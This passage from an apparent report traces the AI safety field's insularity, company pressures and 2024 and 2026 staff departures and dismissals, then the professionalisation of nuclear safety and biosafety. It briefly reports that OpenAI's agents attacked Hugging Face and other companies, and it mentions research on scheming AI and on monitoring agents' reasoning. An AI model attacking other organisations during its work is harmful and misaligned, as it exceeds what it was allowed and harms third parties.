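People in the field have spoken more openly when colleagues asked. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts about the community's mistakes and other topics. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the experts mainly complained that the community's arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular.

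Those who defend the insularity say it saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said he had to vet strangers but could just message people he knew. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, collected the reasons researchers outside universities gave for avoiding the usual conferences, and one was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

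Speed is a good reason to publish a paper before review, but it doesn't explain why so few outsiders check the results afterwards. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations properly. Only one person judged the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%, though that would still be low for research on preventing catastrophes.

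Fashions seem to spread through the network. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for one branch of interpretability "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. University language researchers complain that newcomers to this branch keep rediscovering existing methods. Another group of critics compared studies of scheming AI with the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which scientists who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into the apes' signs. These critics take scheming seriously and want better evidence for it.

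Priorities in the field can also change. Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of the interpretability work that Hendrycks criticised. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that AI safety has broadened in response to critics to include the governance of AI and the safety of whole systems. Most safety papers at the big conferences now come from people with no visible link to the field's organisations. The charge of uniform thinking is therefore stronger against the organisations that share a donor than against AI safety researchers as a whole.

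### Working for the company being checked

Safety researchers at AI companies have a different problem, because their employer sells the product they are checking. The main reason to take such a job anyway is access. Outsiders learned how many agents had attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine its internal records and its staff helped them. Employees can also raise a concern before a model is released, when it is easiest to act on. But access varies, and some employees told Transformer they had little more than academics do.

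A company can limit what its researchers publish without ordering them to lie. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications. Researchers who expected trouble stopped proposing certain projects. According to another account from inside OpenAI, staff could publish good news about AI much more easily than bad. These anonymous accounts are hard to check because unwritten papers leave no record.

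Companies also have a financial reason to favor some kinds of safety research over others. Training a model to follow instructions reduces some dangers and also makes money, because people will pay for a model that does. A test showing that a model should not be released only costs the company money. A company can still choose safety over revenue, as OpenAI did when it paused work in September 2026, but OpenAI did so only after its agents had attacked other companies and the public had found out.

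### The OpenAI departures of 2024

OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and the company disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon had a similar job at Anthropic. Leike was well known, and he could criticise OpenAI without jeopardising his career because a rival wanted to hire him.

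Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had already resigned from OpenAI because he thought it was pursuing superintelligence irresponsibly. Noahpinion lists William Saunders and Steven Adler among others who left for similar reasons. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he thought the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

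After the news site Vox revealed the clause, OpenAI dropped it and released former employees from it. The company said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. Even if nobody lost any money, the threat could have kept people quiet for years. Staff can't depend on being protected this way, because it took one person willing to risk a fortune and a journalist who wrote about it.

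Employees are more powerful when they act together, but they don't always use that power to push for caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Many of them owned shares and were waiting for a chance to sell some at a high price.

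### Speaking out at Anthropic

In July 2026 leading figures in the AI industry signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI work, according to the Greek news site Insider.gr. They said society might need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks, develop safeguards and strengthen oversight, and that competition made it hard for any company to do this alone.

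The statement is weak evidence of whether ordinary employees can speak freely, since some of the signatories run the companies. Noahpinion treats the same executives' later calls for a slowdown as proof of sincerity, because slowing down would let competitors catch up. That is true if only the leading companies slow down, but a slowdown that bound everyone might protect their position, so the executives' support for one is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems.

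Jacob Coxon, who was not an executive, made a clearer break when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had joined earlier in the year after leaving OpenAI, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He still thought its safety efforts were sincere. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Anthropic did not immediately comment.

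Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, rather than on safety, so he was giving up work that makes AI more capable. His posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates at length, compare his two employers. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, while those at Anthropic understood it but believed that nobody else would behave responsibly, so they had to get there first. He urged researchers still at the companies to use the moment to demand different conditions.

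Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He said the company was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not on course to have one. Few companies would let a senior employee say this about their main product, but Anthropic has long presented itself as the developer that takes the danger seriously, so his remarks were closer to its public position than they would have been elsewhere. Criticism of a particular product launch or customer would be a harder test of how much dissent the company tolerates.

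### The OpenAI dismissals of autumn 2026

About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that a manager told him, but not in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

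Korbak believes the real reason for his dismissal was that he had spent months warning that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. The three researchers wrote in an open letter of 8 October that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They asked OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and said the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

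OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also accepted the letter's point about monitoring and said that contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the statement at length.

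Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled. Chan (2026) notes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company gave no further detail about its reasons. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, especially secrets that a thief could misuse. But an employee can also break a rule that managers enforce only against critics. In a similar case in 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner for an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless safety document with outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive.

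The dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, whichever account is true. An OpenAI researcher who now gets a question from METR doesn't know which answer would get them fired. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing rules on what staff may tell evaluators and by letting someone outside the company review the evidence against the three. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni worries OpenAI will use the affair to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI's contracts with assessors should show whether he was right.

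### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a crime or a breach of regulations. These laws are of limited use in AI, where a company can do something very dangerous without breaking any rule. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024. They asked companies to let staff take concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to let them go public if that failed.

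California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives some protection to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. When they report a danger, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, but they don't have to show that the company broke a law. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

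The protection depends heavily on whom the employee tells. The Act covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, to a manager, or to a colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators. If the Act applied to Korbak, his conversations with METR would probably not be protected, but his warnings to managers about monitoring might be. He would have to show that those warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

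Pretraining researchers like Coxon may not be responsible for managing safety risks, in which case the Act would not cover them. It also does little for someone who resigns and then publishes a general warning. European Union whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, but they too apply only to reports of a breach of the law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 that would protect AI employees throughout the United States.

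### The case for a broader base

Donors and employers have so much influence over AI safety partly because few other people have taken part in it. Transformer argues that this was deliberate. For years the field preferred to meet privately with executives and officials, partly because it feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. Industry lobbyists and populist politicians have since entered the public debate that the field avoided. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by AI investors and executives, claims to have raised $140 million. Meanwhile, a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people.

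In April someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about the danger of human extinction. Campaigners against AI condemned the attack, but many people online applauded it. Transformer suggests the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm without first building a large movement that could turn anger into ordinary politics. One attack is weak evidence for that, since large movements have produced violent members too.

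The proposed remedy is to work with people who worry about jobs, surveillance and cyber-attacks. Safety advocates have long feared that these issues would draw attention away from catastrophic risk. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First replied that people who care about current problems may also believe in the catastrophic risk. Polls partly support him, since many Americans worry about both.

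A larger movement could reduce some of the experts' influence, as Belfield expected any move into politics to do, and it could get ahead of the research, as the advocates of cryonics did. Members would also want a say in what the movement asks for, and many would probably prioritize jobs over alignment.

Small donors could pay for some work that no company or large foundation controls, though they could not replace Coefficient Giving. If 100,000 people each gave $100 a year, they would raise $10 million, about 1% of what the foundation expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. That would pay 20 to 35 technical staff at METR's advertised salaries.

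## How did nuclear safety become a profession?

Nuclear safety began inside the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Much of AI safety likewise began inside the organisations whose work it was supposed to make safe.

### Health physics: from eight people to an examination

In 1942 the Manhattan Project set up an eight-person unit at the University of Chicago to protect its workers from radiation. Arthur Compton, who ran the laboratory there, and his deputy Robert Stone wanted people who would work only on protection while letting the project move as fast as possible, according to the encyclopedia chapter *Health Physics*. The new specialism was called health physics, a name that disguised the programme's purpose, according to the National Park Service's *Health Physics*.

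People knew radiation was dangerous decades before the Second World War. A British society began collecting evidence of harm from X-rays in 1899, and American radiologists had a committee on protection from 1920. But before the war few people spent even half their time on the problem, according to Kathren and Tarr's *The Origins of the Health Physics Society* (1974). Radiation protection became a full-time job only when a very large employer hired people to do it.

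Formal training followed in 1944, when the project's laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, started courses. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the nuclear programme after the war, later paid for fellowships there. Elda Anderson, who ran the training from 1949, liked to ask her students where they would be in ten years. She wanted them to have a profession of their own, and several helped to organise it.

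One of them, Saul Harris, proposed a society in a letter to the trade magazine *Nucleonics* in 1952. The editors saw no need for one. The secretary of the American Industrial Hygiene Association replied that radiation protection was just a new part of occupational health, which was his association's subject. The federal civil service likewise classified health physicists as specialised industrial hygienists. In Abbott's terms, an older occupation was claiming jurisdiction over the new problem.

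At a conference in Ohio in June 1955, health physicists voted 180 to 15 to form a society. They chose the name Health Physics Society a year later, when they had 628 members. A committee asked several established associations about a merger and got mostly friendly answers, but recommended staying independent.

Moeller's *History of the American Board of Health Physics* (1972) describes how the society then decided who was competent in a subject that had no examination. In 1958 the society appointed a temporary certification board, which picked 100 people with good reputations and studied their backgrounds to work out minimum requirements. The board then offered to certify all 100 without an examination, and 80 accepted. Some members objected strongly to the method and the haste. Fifteen candidates took the first written examination in June 1960. They scored an average of 58.7%, and 13 of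 them earned certificates.

Moeller's figures suggest that a large minority of the early certificate holders never took the examination. The board had certified 542 people by the end of 1970. About 60% of the 494 candidates who sat the full examination passed, which is roughly 300 people. The other 240 or so seem to have received certificates without it, under a rule that let the board approve well-qualified people who applied by the end of 1960.

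Later applicants faced stricter requirements. They had to be at least 28, have six years of responsible experience and normally a science degree, and pass papers on both theory and practical judgement. The success rate was 80% for applicants with doctorates and 21% for those without a degree.

The certificate was voluntary, but by 1970 several state health departments required the directors of their radiation programmes to hold one. Many states and large cities also required it of the people they approved to carry out radiation surveys. Moeller was finishing four years as the board's chairman, so he had reason to stress these successes, but his data also show that hospitals employed only 2% of applicants and that candidates tended to avoid the questions on X-ray safety. The profession had grown up around the AEC's laboratories, and its members knew most about the problems found there.

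### The agency that promoted reactors and judged their safety

Health physicists could measure a worker's radiation dose and find ways to reduce it, but the Atomic Energy Commission decided whether a reactor was safe enough to build. The commission was also trying to persuade companies to build reactors.

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was already making nuclear weapons, to both promote and regulate commercial nuclear power. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, describe commissioners who feared that strict rules would scare off investors before the industry had properly started. The commissioners also knew that one bad accident could destroy the industry, so promoting it gave them some reason to care about safety. But they thought an accident very unlikely, while a delayed licence was an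 immediate problem.

The conflict was clearest over emergency cooling. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the nuclear reaction stops, so if the cooling water escapes, a backup system has to flood the core before it melts. In 1967 an AEC task force acknowledged that a meltdown could break through the containment building, which made the backup system the main protection for people outside. Yet the AEC diverted money from research on emergency cooling to its favourite project, the fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses.

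In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model of a reactor core. The model was 9 inches long, while a real core is 12 feet. They let the cooling water escape through a break and injected the emergency supply, but steam pressure kept the new water away from the core and about 90% of it ran out through the same break. The test cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict how real emergency systems would behave, though it didn't prove that those systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

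The AEC tried to keep the test results quiet and withheld them even from the congressional committee that supervised it. At the time, it was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor, and electricity companies were pressing for faster licences. In June 1971 it issued interim rules on cooling, hoping to settle the matter. News of the tests got out, and the AEC had to hold hearings that took up 135 days and revealed disagreements among its own experts.

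More honest officials would have handled the tests better, but they would still have faced the same conflict. Each decision to wait for more evidence set back something else the AEC wanted, and outsiders couldn't tell whether a reassuring judgement came from the evidence or from the agency's wish to build reactors. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its political battles, but many people continued to distrust the agency.

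Congress finally divided the AEC after the oil embargo of 1973–74, partly because Nixon wanted reactors licensed faster. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on 19 January 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025). Another agency took over developing nuclear energy.

Walker and Wellock wrote their history for the NRC, which could benefit from a harsh account of the agency it replaced. But they also credit the AEC's regulatory staff with imposing high design standards against the industry's wishes. Splitting the AEC gave regulators like these final authority over safety, but not better knowledge of how accidents happen.

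### How to calculate the chance of a meltdown

There had been too few serious accidents at commercial reactors to estimate their frequency by counting, as regulators can with car crashes. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the danger another way. His *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, appeared in its final form in October 1975.

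Rasmussen's team used probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident down into the smaller failures that lead to it. Engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an event such as "no water reaches the core" back to every pump, valve and cable whose failure could cause it. They then estimate how often each part fails and combine the figures to estimate how likely the event is. They can do this even if no core has ever melted, because they can count failures of parts such as pumps.

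Suppose that a plant develops a dangerous fault 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. Either of two backups can prevent an accident, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the backups fail independently, the expected number of accidents is:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year

That is one accident in 100,000 years.

The answer is badly wrong if something can disable both backups at once. Suppose a fire disables both in one of every 1,000 cases when they are needed. This adds 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years, so the plant is about eleven times as dangerous as first calculated. A third backup would cut the rate to one accident in 10 million years if all three failed independently, but if the same fire would disable it too, the rate stays at about one in 10,000 years.

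A fire of this kind had just happened at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. In March 1975 a technician using a lighted candle to look for air leaks set fire to the insulation around electrical cables that served the control room and the safety systems. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. Better pumps would not have removed this danger, because even a well-built pump doesn't run if its cable has burnt.

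The *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year and concluded that nuclear power was far less dangerous than fires, dam failures or air crashes. Critics replied that the team had left out many routes to an accident and that the summary claimed more than the data supported. In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

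### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water began to escape. The emergency cooling started as designed. The operators, whose instrument readings were confusing, didn't recognise the leak and cut the emergency flow to a trickle. About half the core melted.

The containment building held, and very little radioactivity got out. Even so, about 144,000 people left the area over five days, and for the first time polls found that more people opposed new reactors than supported them. In *Three Mile Island* (2004), Walker calls the accident the most important single event in fifty years of American nuclear power regulation.

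The meltdown at Three Mile Island cast doubt on the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. American power plants had run for only a few hundred reactor-years in total, and at the estimated rate, the chance of a meltdown within the first 500 is about 2.5%. One unlikely event can't refute an estimate, and some of the study's details held up better than its headline figure. It had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the break of a large pipe, which regulators had focused on. Human error turned a small leak into a meltdown at Three Mile Island, and interest in the study's method grew after the accident.

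The operators who cut the flow all held federal licences. The NRC's *Operator Licensing History* explains why the licences guaranteed so little. In 1954 the AEC did not want to license operators, because it thought a plant's owners should judge their own staff. Senator John Bricker objected that the public also had an interest in whether someone pulled the wrong lever, and Congress made licensing compulsory. The AEC then required little more than a test and a medical examination. Until 1973 operators could renew their licences without another test if they showed they had worked safely.

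In 1975, Forrest Remick, who had been an operator, a trainer and an examiner, complained that too many trainees under this system memorised answers to pass the examination and didn't understand how a reactor worked. Four years later, a presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny came to much the same conclusion about Three Mile Island. It found the equipment good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been minor. It blamed those failures mainly on training that had left even senior operators unable to cope with a confusing situation, and it called the NRC's training standards "shallow". A year after the accident, an industry spokesman admitted in Time's *Energy* that companies had trained people to run plants "as if they always ran correctly".

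The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* recommended strict government standards, but warned that obeying regulations does not guarantee safety. The commission said the industry would also have to set and police its own standards. It wanted licence candidates to graduate from accredited training institutions.

The NRC raised the pass mark from 70% to 80%, required more practice on simulators and added a technical adviser to each shift. It also considered requiring senior staff to have university degrees. A panel of personnel experts advised against this in 1982, because graduates would probably leave quickly and had not clearly done better in similar high-stress jobs. In 1989 the NRC settled for encouraging operators to study.

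### How the industry came to police itself

The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, less than nine months after the accident. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of the institute, explains that they did so because an accident at one badly run plant could turn the public against every plant. Each company's future therefore depended on the least careful company in the industry. Most of these companies were local monopolies, so they could share information more easily than direct competitors could.

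They had also learned the danger of not sharing it. In 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The operators there recognised the leak in time, but nobody made sure that operators elsewhere learned from the incident.

INPO's main tool is peer inspection. A team that includes experienced staff on loan from other companies spends about two weeks at a plant, watching operators, looking at maintenance and interviewing managers. The team discusses the plant's weaknesses with the company, and INPO gives the plant a confidential grade. Rees describes private meetings at which chief executives saw how one another's plants had done. An executive might find it much harder to ignore having the worst plant in the group than to ignore a civil servant's complaint.

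Insurance added financial pressure. The companies' jointly owned insurer required its members to belong to INPO and considered INPO's grades when it set premiums. Under a federal law amended in 1975, reactor owners also had to contribute if damages from an accident at any plant exceeded the ordinary insurance, so even a careful company could have to pay for another company's accident.

INPO also began accrediting training. Its assessors checked whether a plant's courses taught what people needed for each job, and in 1985 it set up a National Academy for Nuclear Training to run the process. Within five months it had accredited 131 programmes, but another 610 were still waiting. INPO's president promised to name companies that missed their deadlines.

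Companies fought hard to keep control of this work. In 1982 Congress ordered the NRC to issue regulations or guidance on training. INPO's retiring president, Eugene Wilkinson, told the NRC in 1984 that new rules would halt most of the industry's work on accreditation and "end the march to excellence". The industry also worried that companies would then do only what the rules required. The NRC agreed to delay new rules for two years while INPO showed what it could achieve. Victor Gilinsky, a commissioner who voted against a related concession on operators' experience, said the industry was not yet capable of policing its members.

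Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania soon gave him some support. On 31 March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after discovering that operators and supervisors routinely slept on duty and had also played video games and held rubber-band fights. INPO had complained since 1984 that the plant's managers would not enforce standards, with little effect. After the shutdown, INPO told the company's directors that top management was to blame, and they replaced both the president and the chairman. The plant stayed closed for two years.

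INPO had found the problem three years early but couldn't make the company fix it. Its criticism worked once the NRC had closed the plant and the company was losing money. Peer pressure seems to depend on a regulator behind it, at least when managers don't care what their peers think.

The courts also stopped the NRC from leaving training entirely to the industry. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued because the NRC had issued only policy statements on training. A federal appeals court agreed in 1990 that Congress had asked for binding requirements. The NRC adopted them in 1993 and left INPO's accreditation programme in place.

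Operators still needed individual licences, and for several years the NRC insisted on re-examining all of them itself. One shift supervisor said the week of examinations was worse than his year in Vietnam. By 1992 NRC staff thought many exam failures reflected weak company programmes, and in 1994 the NRC went back to supervising the companies' own re-examinations.

It is hard to know how much safer INPO has made the industry. Emergency shutdowns became much less frequent in the 1980s, and no American power reactor has melted down since 1979. But the NRC tightened its rules in the same years, and companies gained experience. Both INPO and the NRC missed a serious danger at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. INPO keeps its grades confidential so that companies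 will be frank with it, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how often its inspectors are wrong.

### Arms control: influence without licences

Power companies need safety staff every day that a reactor runs. Experts on preventing nuclear war had great influence for a time, but no employer has ever depended on them in this way.

In 1957, 22 scientists and other scholars from both sides of the Cold War met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. The Pugwash conferences came to give Soviet and Western scientists a regular way to talk. Meanwhile, analysts at RAND, a Californian research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, were studying how a nuclear war might begin. They feared that if either side could destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack, both would be tempted to strike first in a crisis. Agreements that made such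 an attack pointless would therefore reduce the danger even if neither side disarmed.

In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler studied how this idea became policy. American experts developed it in the late 1950s, and some later advised the Kennedy administration. One of their conclusions was that missile defences could be dangerous, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack. Soviet scientists heard the idea at Pugwash and similar meetings. Soviet leaders at first saw nothing wrong with defending their own people, but in 1972 they signed a treaty with the United States that strictly limited missile defences.

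Adler explains convincingly where the idea came from, but he is less convincing on whether the experts caused the treaty. Missile defences were very expensive and unlikely to stop a large attack, so both governments had reasons to limit them that had little to do with Pugwash or RAND.

Arms control experts never gained the power to decide who could practise. Anyone can advise a government on nuclear weapons, and no law requires a minister to consult anyone with a particular qualification. The United States created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, which gave the field some secure posts, but merged it into the State Department in 1999.

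Outside government, the field depends heavily on foundations. In 2021 its largest private donor, the MacArthur Foundation, announced that it would stop funding the field after a final round of grants, so research groups had to find other money or shrink. An electricity company, by contrast, has to keep licensed operators at its reactors even if its directors lose interest in safety. Arms control experts also have less to advise on, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

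### The nuclear workforce in 2026

Reactor operators still need licences, and health physicists still have a certification exam. The American Board of Health Physics' *About ABHP* describes the exam's two parts, one on fundamentals and another that includes practical applications. People who pass must keep up their certification through a programme that the American Academy of Health Physics dates to 1977. The Health Physics Society has members in all 50 US states, in hospitals, universities, government and industry.

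In 2015 the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements warned that the United States was heading for a shortage of radiation professionals as older ones retired. President Trump wants to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050, which would require many more of these professionals, as well as more operators and inspectors.

The NRC is under pressure to move faster. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) traces five decades of attempts to reform it, including a "near-death experience" in the 1990s. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to revise its mission so that regulation does not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. In May 2025 Trump's Executive Order 14300 ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, to reorganise, possibly with job cuts, and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026.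 In June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of its commissioners.

Longstreth and colleagues favour targeted reforms. They wrote for the Energy Innovation Reform Project, a non-profit that promotes new energy technology, so they are likely to sympathise with complaints about slow licensing. An 18-month deadline may be reasonable if the NRC has enough experienced reviewers to meet it. If it doesn't, its staff will have to choose, as the AEC did, between delaying a reactor and approving it before they have answered every safety question.

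## How did biosafety and biosecurity become professions?

Biosafety, like nuclear safety, began in a secret American weapons programme. It protects people from accidents with dangerous organisms, such as dropping a dish and releasing bacteria into a corridor. Biosecurity protects them from the theft and deliberate misuse of those organisms, such as an employee taking bacteria home to make a weapon. Many institutions must now have a biosafety officer, and biosafety specialists can take an exam to prove their competence. Biosecurity experts have advised governments for decades, but few have needed a particular qualification.

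### The safety division at Camp Detrick

During the Second World War the US Army built a biological weapons laboratory at Camp Detrick in Maryland, where many workers caught the diseases they were studying. Arnold Wedum, a doctor and bacteriologist, arrived in 1946, according to *Pandora's Gamble* (2023), and his team investigated the many ways microbes escape during ordinary laboratory work. By 1955 his safety division had 25 to 30 people.

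One of its investigations followed an accident in which a dropped glass dish infected five people. Two fell ill with tularaemia, a serious bacterial disease, and three had no symptoms. Barbeito and Kruse, in *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*, describe how the safety staff re-enacted the accident by dropping 20 glass dishes of a substitute bacterium. Air samplers detected it 70 feet away in a hallway. Spraying disinfectant on the broken glass threw more bacteria into the air, while plastic dishes released less when they fell. Detrick switched to plastic dishes and told staff to clean up spills with soaked towels.

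Even a good microbiologist might have used the spray, so this was knowledge that a specialist could claim. But that knowledge had limits. A joint study with New York University could not identify the main causes of infections at Detrick, although staff cooperated and knew that nobody would punish them for reporting an exposure. In 1960 the division attributed a large fall in infections to better vaccines. In 1975 the microbiologist Robert Pike presented data on 3,921 laboratory infections from several countries, and known accidents explained only 18% of them.

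### Meetings for people with secret clearances

Fourteen people from the Army's three main biological weapons laboratories met at Detrick in April 1955 to compare their safety problems, and all of them needed a secret clearance to attend. Two months later, health physicists met in Ohio and voted to form a society. Biosafety specialists did not form one until 1984.

Secrecy explains some of the delay. The conference opened a few sessions to outsiders in 1957. In 1964 the organisers stopped including classified material, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, sent someone for the first time. There were also few full-time jobs outside the government. In 1973 the conference held a session called "To Organize or Not to Organize", but its members carried on without an association.

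### The moratorium and Asilomar

By then biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread the virus's genes, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with this "recombinant" DNA until they could discuss the dangers, and as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

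About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work needed little more than good laboratory practice. Riskier work needed sealed cabinets, special ventilation or weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Scientists would continue to put off the most dangerous experiments.

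NIH turned these principles into detailed Guidelines, which it released on 23 June 1976, the day after Wedum died. At that autumn's safety conference, Maxine Singer, one of Asilomar's organisers, explained why people were worried, and the safety specialist Emmett Barkley explained the four levels of containment. The molecular biologists had decided which experiments were dangerous, but they relied on Wedum's successors to contain them. According to Kruse and Barbeito's continuation of the association's history, engineers began refitting a former weapons laboratory at Detrick in January 1977 for recombinant DNA work at the highest containment level.

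Critics have long said that Asilomar let scientists define the problem too narrowly. Most of the participants were molecular biologists who wanted to do the experiments, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private.

Defenders reply that the scientists had stopped their own work though no law required it, and that a wider agenda would have prevented agreement in less than four days. The feared epidemics never came, and NIH began relaxing the rules within a few years. This is a strong defence of how Asilomar handled accidents, but it does not answer the complaint about weapons, since the Soviet Union was secretly expanding a programme that later used genetic engineering to make them. A different agenda at Asilomar probably could not have stopped that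 programme, but it might have led American scientists to think about misuse before 2001.

### How a condition on grants created jobs

NIH could not make the Guidelines law, so it made them a condition of its grants. A university that accepted the money had to set up a committee to review recombinant DNA experiments. By 1980 it also had to appoint a biological safety officer if its researchers worked at the two highest containment levels. The University of Miami (2014) lists the use of a single vessel holding more than 10 litres as another reason an officer is required. The officer inspects laboratories, investigates accidents and advises researchers. NIH can withdraw money from an institution that breaks the rules, so a university with millions of dollars in grants had a good reason to employ an officer.

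Researchers could also lose funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and NIH took away some of his funding.

Yale left safety to individual researchers until 1970, when it created an advisory committee. It set up a Department of Biological Safety in 1978, two years after the Guidelines appeared. Research on cancer viruses and a new federal law on workplace safety had already increased the demand for specialists, so the Guidelines were only one cause of such changes.

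Few people were trained in biosafety, so universities usually gave the job to a senior scientist who knew some microbiology or to a safety specialist who knew no biology, according to ABSA International's *Professional Credentials in Biosafety*. The University of North Carolina started master's and doctoral programmes in the field around 1980. The American Biological Safety Association, now ABSA International, was founded in 1984 and had more than 800 members by the late 1990s.

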